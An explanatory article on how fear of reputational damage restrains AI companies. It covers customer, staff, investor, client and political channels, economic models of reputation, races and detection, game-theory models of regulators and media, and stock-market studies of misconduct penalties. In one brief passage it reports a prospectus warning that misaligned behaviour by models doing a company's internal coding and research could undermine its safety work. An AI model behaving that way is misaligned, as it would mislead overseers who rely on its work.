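# Reputational cost as an informal safety constraint on AI companies

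## What reputational cost is and how it reaches an AI company

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In it Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude could cause "significant reputational harm" whichever side won in court. Customers might delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

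A reputational cost is whatever a company loses when customers, staff, investors, partners or politicians treat it worse because of what they learn about its conduct. Companies sometimes hold back a risky product or turn down a contract because they fear such losses. That fear is an informal constraint because no official enacts or enforces it. It matters more in AI than in older industries because many AI laws are new or still in draft.

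### Reputational cost and formal rules

A formal rule is a law, regulation, court order or government order backed by a penalty or force. Regulators apply formal rules when they fine a company, refuse it a licence or order a product off the market, and judges apply them when they make a company pay for harm its product did. An identifiable official decides, and the company can usually appeal. Reputational cost comes from many people who each decide how to treat the company, based on whatever facts reach them. They need not think the company broke a rule, and nobody adds up the total. Researchers estimate a figure by subtracting fines, damages and clean-up costs from the company's whole loss. They call the remainder the reputational penalty, and it is the part of reputational cost that they can measure.

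Anthropic's dispute with the US government involves both formal penalties and reputational cost. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Because the label was a formal act, Anthropic could challenge it in court. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. If a private firm delays buying Claude because of the dispute, that is a reputational cost. No order requires the delay, and Anthropic cannot sue the firm over it.

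Fear of government action differs from fear of public opinion, even when no official has yet acted against the company. After a government order hit Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. If OpenAI did hold back for that reason, its restraint would be due to formal rules.

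Legal and reputational pressure also affect each other. Bad news can set off a lawsuit or an investigation, which then uncovers what managers knew, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped the harm. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a Columbia Law School site, explains that outsiders judge the company on those facts. *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) argues that a company that breaks a rule despite a heavy fine looks especially willing to break it. But a heavy fine also pushes less scrupulous companies to comply, so observers learn less from compliance about whom to trust. The reputational gap between offenders and other companies can therefore widen or narrow as fines rise, and a government that weakens a law cannot assume that reputational pressure will stay the same.

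In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) identify three sources of pressure on a company to make its products safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. Loss of reputation works mainly through market forces. They thought all three seemed weaker for AI companies than for most industries, and much of their reasoning depends on what people outside the company can find out.

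### The five channels

Misconduct alone costs a company no reputation. Somebody has to find out, and then has to do something that the company feels.

A company loses a chatbot subscriber over its conduct only if the subscriber hears of it, connects it with the product on their phone and cancels. Subscribers have difficulty learning about conduct that concerns safety. Askell and her co-authors compare AI models with aviation software, which consumers cannot evaluate, and people who cannot tell which product is riskier cannot pay less for it. Users react instead to what reaches the news, as in the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Iacobucci separates deliberate punishment from self-interested avoidance. Punishing a company requires some sacrifice and achieves little unless many others join in, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Avoidance needs no organising,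 because anyone who has learned that a company makes a bad partner benefits from staying away. A boycott over a military contract depends mostly on conviction, since the contract does subscribers no direct harm.

Employees learn much more than customers do, and may know about a failed test or an unreleased model long before them. Acting on that knowledge is the hard part, because they have to refuse the work, sign a petition, quit or talk to a reporter, and this affects the company only if replacements are scarce or outsiders pay attention. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. That same week, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* discussed the episode as a problem for the lawyers who had to describe such risks to future shareholders.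 People can also put pressure on a company less visibly, by never applying to work there. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect a company with a better reputation for safety to attract the best talent and the most customers more easily.

Investors and lenders must come to believe that the conduct will reduce what they get back, or else they must have a rule of their own against it. Such a rule is an exclusion policy: a bank or fund refuses to finance a whole type of business. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write an investor's valuation of an AI project as

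RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. A scandal can lower the first term or raise the second. In a boom λ is small, so investors barely mark down a risky company. E(X) is also a private return, which leaves out harm to everybody else unless someone makes the company pay for it. Tomei and his co-authors concede that the formula can miss ethical and regulatory risks, reputational damage among them.

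Investors' worries affect a company only if they act on them in a way that reaches it. Selling shares to another investor lowers the share price but takes no cash out of the business, while refusing to put in new money leaves the company short if it needs that money. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, which suggests it could ignore nervous investors for a while. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will have to raise more. Shareholders also cannot easily outvote the management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders organised will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, although an independent trust elects the majority of the board.

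Business clients can investigate an AI supplier more thoroughly than consumers can. They can demand an audit, write safety standards into their purchasing rules and question the seller before signing. They usually want to know whether the model will fail in their own systems or embarrass them in front of their customers. They also have milder responses than leaving. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers have had to offer unlimited indemnities, promises to cover any loss, to keep up their sales. Such a concession costs the supplier something even when the client stays. Leaving can be hard. *Anthropic* (2026), by the investor-data firm PitchBook, describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as so deeply embedded in clients' software pipelines and compliance systems that a better model elsewhere would not dislodge it.

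Politicians need only learn that voters are angry to respond, but their responses take time. A hearing embarrasses a company within weeks, while a bill may take years and may fail. Until a bill passes, the company loses goodwill and faces the prospect of something worse. Once it passes, the company faces a formal rule. Political pressure can also punish caution, because reputational cost pushes a company towards whatever its audiences want, which need not be safety. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its stance on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon began with a refusal, and other companies might conclude from it that refusing damages a reputation.

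### Why some companies have more to fear

How much each channel matters depends on where a company's money comes from. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Google's Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. OpenAI therefore has many consumers who could leave. Anthropic has far fewer, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead over rivals largely to an early focus on business customers. That focus protects it from an ordinary consumer boycott but leaves it dependent on the trust of corporate buyers. The investment analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists damage to that trust among the ways a safety failure would hurt shareholders, along with legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security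 costs and slower deployments.

A government agency can switch suppliers like any other customer, but the government can also issue orders to the company. Selling to governments therefore makes a company more sensitive to officials' opinions, and may make it less sensitive to the opinions of users or staff who dislike the work.

A parent company with other income can support an unpopular AI product through a bad year. Google has its advertising business, and the AI developer xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX. According to Gizmodo, the prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 public offering did not focus on public sentiment, although AI was arguably the main source of the future revenue it described, while Anthropic was reportedly listing the backlash against AI as a key risk. This difference is weak evidence at best, because lawyers draft risk disclosures to protect companies from lawsuits, and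 the two companies' lawyers may have judged the matter differently. Having other businesses also creates a risk, since a scandal over one AI tool could hurt unrelated products.

Developers of openly downloadable models, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, lose little when a user leaves in disgust, because people who run downloaded copies pay no subscription. The developers also cannot recall those copies if the release turns out badly. Most of the pressure therefore has to come before release, from staff, investors or politicians.

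### Five questions to ask of any case

Fear of these losses deters a company only when it expects to lose more than it would gain by going ahead. Five questions help show whether that was likely in a given case and whether the fear made any difference.

1. Could the audience see the conduct? Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by public release, by sale to a client or inside the company, and outsiders see the last of these least. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, and its prospectus acknowledges that misaligned behaviour there could undermine its safety work, as Nolan reports. Users would see none of this. A company that worried only about publicity could keep a dangerous model off the market and go on running it indoors.

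2. Was the harmed party a counterparty or a third party? A counterparty is anyone who does business with the company: a customer, employee, supplier, lender or investor. A third party is someone it harms without doing business with them. Researchers writing at VoxEU, an economics site, found that share prices fell on average by nine times the fine when a firm had wronged its trading partners, and did not react when the victims were third parties. The distinction is awkward for AI, because some of the worst dangers fall on outsiders. A hospital that criminals attack with AI-written malware may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

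3. Could the audience leave cheaply? Someone with a free chatbot account can switch in minutes. A bank that has built a model into its software cannot, and an engineer may have to give up pay or unvested shares. An audience that is furious but stuck may impose no cost at all.

4. Did conduct change, or only words? Companies answer criticism with apologies, principles and voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to keep. A cancelled contract, a delayed release or a withdrawn feature is better evidence, particularly if the company gave up revenue for it.

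5. Did the change last? Attention moves on, and audiences change their minds. Durability is a particular worry with stigma, which is disapproval attached to a whole line of business, such as arms making, whatever a single company in it does. A war or a new threat can make the entire trade respectable again, without any company in it having behaved better.

### Restraint that leaves no record

When fear of reputational damage stops a company from releasing a product, nobody is harmed and the company usually announces nothing, while the harmful releases it fails to prevent make news. People who judge the constraint by counting scandals will therefore tend to underrate it.

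Some cases do surface, generally by accident or because an executive chose to talk. Engineers at Google and Meta built tools that could identify strangers by their faces, but executives were reluctant to release them, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported. Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google, said in 2011 that this was the one technology the company had developed and decided to withhold as too dangerous, the journalist Kashmir Hill recalled in an interview on KUNC (2023). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an internal meeting in 2021 that using the technology to identify someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the public needed to debate it, according to a summary by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. If Schmidt had kept quiet and Bosworth's remarks had stayed inside Meta, outsiders would have had little evidence of this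 reluctance. The same is largely true of the models that AI companies now withhold. The public knows about staff fears that some are too unsafe to release because more than two dozen sources spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

Evidence of restraint can also mislead in the other direction. A company may claim that it withheld a product on principle when the product was late, costly or not very good. Even when the restraint is real, the motive may not be fear for the company's reputation. OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model in September 2026, and the headline of Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* gives safety concerns as the reason. Those concerns could reflect conscience, fear of liability, fear of bad press or all three. The motive can be just as unclear in ordinary product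 work. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to offend anyone, which protects the company's reputation. But Delaney and colleagues point out that it also makes the chatbot more helpful, so a company with no reputation to protect would still have reason to do it.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing than by counting. They can compare companies that could build the same thing but had different amounts to lose, or one company before and after its audience changed its mind. Face search allows a rough comparison of the first kind. Google and Meta held back, but their caution did not keep face search off the market, because PimEyes, a much smaller service, offered it to the public. No US federal law governed the technology, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that copies of PimEyes would probably spread. The contrast between the companies fits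 the idea that those with more reputation at stake are more careful, though Google and Meta were also far richer targets for a lawsuit.

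## Models of when fear for a reputation deters a risky release

Google and Meta had far more to lose from face search than PimEyes did, and they held back. Economists have worked out how much a company must stand to lose before caution is in its interest. They first studied ordinary goods whose quality buyers can judge only after buying them, and researchers have since adapted the reasoning to AI.

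### The value of repeat business

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers care only about money, that customers know whose product they are buying, and that when one customer gets a shoddy product, all the others hear of it and never trust the firm's promises again. Even then, a firm that charges a competitive price will cheat, because honest sales only cover its costs and it loses nothing when customers leave. Honesty is more profitable than cheating only if customers pay a premium that the firm would lose by cheating.

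Suppose that customers' trust brings a company extra profit of π each period, and that it could gain G, once, by cheating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the company puts on money one period away. Staying honest for good brings in

π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ)

Cheating brings in π + G now and nothing afterwards. Taking π from both sides, the company stays honest if

πδ/(1 − δ) ≥ G

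The left-hand side is what the company's reputation is worth to it today. If π is $50 million a year and δ is 0.9, the reputation is worth $450 million, and the company would turn down a one-off gain of $400 million. If δ is 0.5, the reputation is worth only $50 million and the company would take the money, even though its customers think equally well of it in both cases.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached the same condition for a market with many levels of quality. A firm cheats by cutting quality while charging the old price until buyers notice, so G is the production cost it saves. With an interest rate of r per period, δ equals 1/(1 + r), and the condition becomes π ≥ rG. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the working paper behind that article, explains that the effective r can be much larger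 than a bank's interest rate because buyers may purchase rarely, discover the flaw late, change their minds slowly or never spot the flaw. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to judge even after purchase.

If buyers miss a product's true quality with probability γ each period, the interest rate r becomes r/(1 − γ). At 5% interest, a company that could gain $400 million by cheating needs a premium of $20 million a year to stay honest if buyers always notice quality, and $200 million a year if they miss it nine times in ten. Shapiro also found that a legal minimum standard lowers the premium, because a company that cannot go below the standard saves less by cheating. The law can therefore make reputation a more effective deterrent even for companies that already exceed the minimum.

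AI companies only partly meet Klein and Leffler's assumptions. Subscribers know whose chatbot they are using, but they rarely hear of a safety failure inside the company, and a fast-growing service has many new customers. Klein and Leffler acknowledged that a steady inflow of uninformed or forgetful customers would raise the gain from cheating, and therefore the premium needed to deter it.

### What a race does to the calculation

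The weight δ reflects both the interest rate and the chance that a company will still be earning its premium next year. At 5% interest, δ is about 0.9 if the company is 95% sure of this, and about 0.5 if it thinks the chance is only slightly better than even. A race to release first lowers δ if managers believe that the winner will take most of the customers. It also raises G, since releasing early might win the market. Growth in the premium makes a reputation more valuable. At δ = 0.5, a reputation that would be worth $50 million without growth is worth $150 million if the premium rises by 50% a year. A company in a race may therefore still have a valuable reputation to protect if it expects to survive and grow.

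*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race in which two companies compete for a large prize. A company that skips safety work develops its product s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Without oversight, the two companies do better jointly by being careful once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. However, companies that copy whichever strategy earns more settle on safety only once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners doubles the speed, those thresholds are 50% and about 83%. At risks between the two thresholds, companies tend to cut corners even though both would gain from stopping. The calculation counts only the companies' own winnings. Including harm to outsiders would widen the range of risks at which caution is worthwhile but companies still cut corners.

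### The chance of getting caught

Klein and Leffler's customers always find out. When an AI model causes harm, somebody has to notice it and trace it to that model. Let p be the chance that this happens, L the reputational loss that follows and F the fine or damages. A company that cares only about money, and neither fears nor enjoys risk, holds back if

G < p(L + F)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would bring in $400 million, with a 10% chance that any harm comes to light and a reputational loss of $2 billion if it does. With no fine, the expected loss is $200 million, so the company goes ahead. Adding a fine of $3 billion raises the expected loss to $500 million, so the company holds back. Stock-market studies have tried to measure reputational losses and fines in other industries.

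Neither threat would have been enough by itself, since the fine adds only $300 million to the expected loss. So a government can deter a company with a smaller fine when customers will also leave. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* similarly argues that a legal penalty too small to make ordinary fraud unprofitable may still lead firms to be honest, because honest sales at high prices are profitable too.

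A reputation worth $2 billion at δ = 0.9 implies a premium of about $222 million a year. If a race cuts δ to 0.5, the same premium makes the reputation worth only $222 million, and a 10% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $22 million. The fine then has to provide nearly all the deterrence. It also has to do so when the victims are third parties, if share prices do not react to harm of that kind, as research published on VoxEU suggests. L is then close to zero, and at p = 10% the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

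Raising p, the chance of detection, strengthens deterrence whatever the penalty. In the example with no fine, any chance above 20% would deter the release. But detection takes skilled people with a reason to look hard. Bova and colleagues examined a proposal for governments to license private inspectors and require AI companies to hire them. Paying inspectors only when they catch someone works badly, because companies behave when a capable inspector is watching, so that inspector catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in better tests. They propose paying inspectors every time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government therefore needs enough expertise to spot those misses.

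### Harm larger than the company

The inequality assumes that L and F can be large enough to match the harm, but a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and everyone would know which company was to blame. The expected harm to society is $100 million, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. The company would therefore not buy a $70 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though society would benefit from it.

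The gap grows with the harm. At $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost to society is $1 billion, while the company's expected loss is still $50 million. A heavier fine does not help, since a bankrupt company cannot pay it, and angrier customers cannot take away more than the whole business. A start-up worth $1 billion would have an expected loss of only $1 million from the same danger. Prison terms for executives would add to the deterrent, as would executives' own dread of the harm itself. But the worst AI accidents that people worry about would do far more damage than the company could lose through fines and reputational cost combined.

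### Approval before release

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes may release a product it should not. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares making a developer pay for harm with requiring it to get approval. In the model, one developer sells a product to N households over two periods. The product may harm the person who uses it, and everyone else as well.

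Users lower the price they will pay by the harm they expect to suffer, so the developer has a reason to care about that harm. The price does not reflect harm to anyone else. Without intervention, the developer counts only its own share of that harm, one part in N + 1.

If a developer must pay for all the damage that occurs and agrees with everyone else about the risks, it makes the choices society would want. A more optimistic developer may release a product that society would want withheld. Suppose a release would earn the developer $400 million, and society expects it to cause $600 million in damage but the developer expects only $300 million. The developer releases the product because it expects to profit. A tax charged in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would overstate their pessimism to pay less. Optimism also weakens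 reputational fear, because managers who think an accident is unlikely also think a scandal is unlikely.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can reach the best outcome with two decisions, without needing to learn what the developer privately believes. The regulator first allows a full release or limits the product to a trial with a set number of users. Once the results are in, it approves or withdraws the product.

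The scheme depends on being able to undo the first step. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing the product ends its effects, and that a trial can reveal harm that would otherwise emerge later. Neither assumption holds for a downloadable model, whose copies nobody can recall. A cap on licences would also not restrict a model that the developer uses only internally. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the best outcome by society's expectations and give the regulator the same expectations, so a regulator with poor judgement would do worse than their result suggests.

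### Shared reputations

When one AI company has an accident, its rivals may also lose customers and political goodwill. Klein and Leffler noted in 1981 that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, one firm's bad batch reduces sales for the whole industry. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group in which outsiders can see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by the group's past behavior. A careful newcomer to a group with a bad reputation gets less credit for its care, and so has less reason to be careful. The model can explain lasting stereotypes by a group's history, without assuming that its members have anything else in common.

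Later researchers described an industry's reputation as a commons, like a pasture that every herder can overgraze. Suppose each of five AI companies would lose $1 billion if any one of them had a serious accident, and one company could cut its own chance of an accident by ten percentage points for $150 million. Doing so would save that company only $100 million on average, so it does not spend the money, even though it would also save the other four a combined $400 million.

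Those four have a strong reason to press the fifth to be careful. They might share safety standards, inspect one another or refuse to work with a company that falls short. But pressing takes effort, and each would prefer that the other three did it. Some industries have still organised to police themselves, with varying success. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the joint efforts of European chlorine makers, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the least careful member determines the reputation of all. In that case, a company that spends heavily on safety gains little unless the others do the same.

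Careless rivals also reduce the value of a careful company's reputation. If there is a 10% chance each year that another company's accident will destroy the public's trust in AI companies, a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.81. The reputation worth $450 million in the earlier example is then worth about $213 million, and the company is more tempted to take the short-term profit from a risky release.

All this assumes that the public blames the technology. If people blame the company instead, its customers can move to rivals, so each company has a reason to be visibly safer than the others. An accident should hurt all AI companies if it looks like a flaw in AI models generally, but only one if it looks like bad management.

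### Games with users, journalists and regulators

Since 2024, overlapping groups of researchers, several of them at Teesside University in England, have built models of AI companies and the people who watch them. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their own best move. Successful strategies spread, and the researchers look for combinations of strategies that last.

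Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, began with three groups of players. Users either trust an AI product and adopt it or stay away. Developers either build safely at an extra cost c or save the money. Regulators either do their job, which costs them something, or shirk. A developer's net gain from safety is

Fxz − c

where F is the fine, x is the share of users who trust and z is the share of regulators who do their job. In the basic version no regulator ever gains by working. Its budget depends on how many people adopt AI, and enforcement only adds to its costs. So regulators shirk, z falls to zero and the size of the fine makes no difference.

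Alalawi and colleagues offer two remedies. The government can reward regulators who catch unsafe developers, which helps if the product is not too dangerous for users. Alternatively, users can check the regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI when that record is bad, which threatens the regulator's budget. This pushes regulators to do their job, provided that enforcement is not too expensive. Regulators are still needed, however, because the developer's incentives are the same as before, and only the fine makes safety worth its cost.

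Users need to get their information from someone. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore added commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against a product. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate and learn the truth, or pay nothing and guess, getting it wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation earns the commentator b_I in reputation, and a wrong one costs c_w. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when

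c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w)

Developers then build safely as long as safety costs them less than they earn from adoption. When both conditions hold, safe products and trusting users can persist while the regulators do nothing.

The condition on journalists is harder to meet than the one on developers. In the examples Balabanova and colleagues give, a guess is wrong half the time and a mistake costs one unit. If a correct call also earns one unit, investigating is better than guessing when it costs 0.5. When it costs 5, a correct call would have to earn more than nine. Developers meet their condition more easily because safety costs them 0.5 and adoption earns them 4. Balabanova and colleagues assume that an investigation always finds the truth and that every user acts on it, so an unsafe developer sells nothing. In the earlier inequality, this means that p is 100% and L is the company's entire sales.

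The media can replace the regulator only by investigating developers directly. In a second version of the model, commentators investigate the regulators instead, and developers build safely only if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. In both versions, if unsafe AI leaves its users worse off than no AI, there is a second stable outcome in which nobody investigates, trusts, regulates or builds safely, and a society that starts near it stays there.

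The same team had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. The models playing commentators investigated when the reward was high enough, as the theory predicts. The results fitted the theory less well when the commentators watched the regulators. The instructions listed every payoff, so the exercise is weak evidence of how real editors or officials would behave.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, removed the regulator altogether and made the reporting imperfect. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free outlet that is no better than a coin toss, or pay for a good outlet that is right with probability q. If everyone follows the good outlet, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. Safety then pays if

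(2q − 1)b > c

where b is the income from full adoption. With reporting that is 90% accurate and b at 0.4, developers can afford to spend up to 0.32 on safety. Users do not all buy good reporting, though, and in the simulations safe development broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25. It also broke down when good reporting cost users more than about 0.35.

In this model, once most products are safe, users stop paying for good reporting and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then move in, good reporting becomes worth buying again and the cycle restarts. Some populations collapse instead. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no users. In one example, a population that began with half its developers safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed. Collapse was permanent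 only where nobody tried a new strategy at random. Safe development returned in smaller simulated populations that allowed these random changes.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines complacency among users who deal with the same developer repeatedly, and treats trust as checking less often. In its main example, a safe product costs the developer an extra 0.5 per round, adoption earns it 4, and the punishment for an unsafe product is only 0.1. If a user always checks and leaves after one bad experience, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round, while an unsafe one makes a single sale in ten rounds and averages 0.39. Safety is far more profitable in this case, as in Klein and Leffler's model of repeated sales. If the user never checks, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round, more than the safe developer's 3.5. Universal, unquestioning trust in safe products can therefore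 last only if the punishment exceeds the extra cost of safety.

In the simulations, developers stayed safe as long as some users remained vigilant and checking cost little, even though the punishment was a fifth of what safety cost. When a check cost 0.5, against the 4 that a user gains from a safe product, developers alternated between safe and unsafe behaviour. When it cost 1, most became unsafe and users stopped using AI. More developers stayed safe when players learned from their own experience and kept trying alternatives. In one such run, 56% were still safe when a check cost 2. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits, published test reports and independent evaluations, all of which lower the cost of checking.

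In each of these four models, users avoid an unsafe product only because it is bad for them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harm to society at large.

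## Stock-market studies of what misconduct costs a company

Economists can use share prices to check whether real customers, lenders and suppliers are as self-interested as the users in those models, because a company's share price falls when investors expect these groups to leave or demand better terms. They have measured such falls since the early 1980s, mostly at companies that had falsified their accounts, recalled faulty goods or broken environmental laws.

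### From a share price to a reputational penalty

An event study measures how a company's share price moves, relative to the market, when news breaks. The first step is to estimate what the share would have done anyway. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula for the abnormal return, the part of a day's movement that the wider market does not explain:

AR = R − α − βR_m

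R is the share's return on the day, and R_m is the market's. α is the share's usual drift, and β is how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Researchers estimate α and β from about a year of earlier prices.

A study that doesn't adjust for the market's overall movement can find a scandal effect where there is none. In October 2018 the press reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting algorithm that discriminated against women. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) links the news to an 8% fall in Amazon's shares, from $93.52 on October 9 to $85.97 on October 11. But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 5% over the same two days. If Amazon's shares tended to move 1.5 times as much as the market (a β of 1.5, chosen for illustration), the market's fall would account for a drop of nearly 8%, almost all of Amazon's decline.

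The second step converts the abnormal return into a dollar amount and subtracts the costs the law imposes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has an abnormal return of −4%, so its shareholders lose $400 million. If it then pays $90 million in fines and settlements and $60 million to clean up, the remaining $250 million is the reputational penalty. This is the profit investors expect the company to lose through lower sales and more expensive contracts and loans.

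The reputational penalty is calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. If investors in this example had expected a fine of $300 million, $210 million of the apparent reputational loss would really be due to the expected fine. Leaks make the penalty look too small, because a share price that has already fallen on rumours falls less on the day of the announcement. A share price can also move by several per cent on an ordinary day, so a single case is weak evidence and researchers average over many.

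### When the victims do business with the company

The largest penalties appear in cases of accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 actions that the US government brought over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. In these cases, a third item has to be subtracted from the total, because false accounts inflate the share price and part of the fall only returns it to where honest accounts would have put it.

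The companies lost 38% of their market value on average. Of that loss, 24.5% was the price correction, 8.8% was expected legal penalties and 66.6% was lost reputation. For a company worth $1 billion, those averages mean a loss of $380 million, including about $253 million from lost reputation. Regulators and courts made the company itself pay in only 231 of the 585 cases.

Losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, as Klein and Leffler's model predicts. Implicit contracts are understandings that courts would not easily enforce, such as a supplier's expectation of repeat orders.

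The evidence on faulty products is similar but less settled. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the recalls themselves cost, but Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) rechecked the car recalls and found little effect. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* that an airline's shares fell when a crash was its own fault and did not react otherwise. Passengers have much more reason to avoid an airline that was careless than one that was unlucky.

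### When the victims are outsiders

Pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. They concluded that the law disciplines these companies more than reputation does.

The asset manager Mirova gives the figures behind that conclusion in a summary also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when that report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of formal charges. In cases with data on penalties, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and compliance and clean-up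 cost an average of $93.6 million. These costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the shares had lost only 0.62%.

Those last two averages imply a negative reputational penalty, but this more likely reflects timing than any improvement in the company's standing. Some cases first reached the newspapers at settlement, when the news may have relieved investors who expected worse. Without those cases, reputation accounted for about 20.5% of the loss in share value, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Share losses were also related to the size of the eventual fine or damage award but not to the clean-up cost or the type of harm, which suggests that investors were estimating what a court would order.

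The data end before social media and before most funds paid attention to companies' environmental records, so the result might have been out of date. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the original analysis and repeated it on newer cases. The reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero, and share prices fell by less than before. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value, so the fine alone is a weaker deterrent than it used to be.

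Karpoff's explanation is that the reputational penalty depends on whether the victims can protect themselves by changing how they deal with the company. A lender that learns of false accounts charges more interest, and a cheated customer buys elsewhere. Mirova reports that in his earlier work on fraud, lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty, because the victims were people the company traded with. A family living downstream from a polluting steelworks has no business to withdraw, and the steelworks' customers get the same steel as before. Those customers could leave because they object to the pollution, but investors evidently do not expect many to.

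Fraud and pollution differ in more than their victims, though, because false accounts show that managers lie, while a spill may show only that a pipe was old. Comparing firms within one industry partly solves this problem. *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, examines British financial firms that regulators had punished. It is the source of the VoxEU figures mentioned earlier, which showed a reputational loss only when the victims were trading partners. Since all the firms were in finance and had broken financial rules, the difference is harder to attribute to anything other than who the victims were.

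### Which AI harms investors might punish

None of those studies covers AI, so applying them to AI companies is an inference. A chatbot that gives its user dangerous advice harms a counterparty. Other users, and parents choosing an app for a child, have a selfish reason to go elsewhere, and a business client has reason to fear the same failure in its own product. If a model instead helps a swindler write convincing messages to pensioners, the victims aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere, while the swindler got what he wanted from the model. Judging by the evidence from pollution, the developer should then lose little beyond what courts and regulators make it pay.

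The line between harming clients and harming strangers is less sharp for an AI developer than for a steelworks. A bank that hears a model was used to swindle strangers may reason that the same model could help someone defraud the bank, and conclude that the developer is careless. How often clients reason this way is unknown.

Companies' risk warnings to investors offer some indirect evidence. Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the warnings filed before and after each one, using AI models to sort both by type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before the incident or in the next filing, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at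 large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

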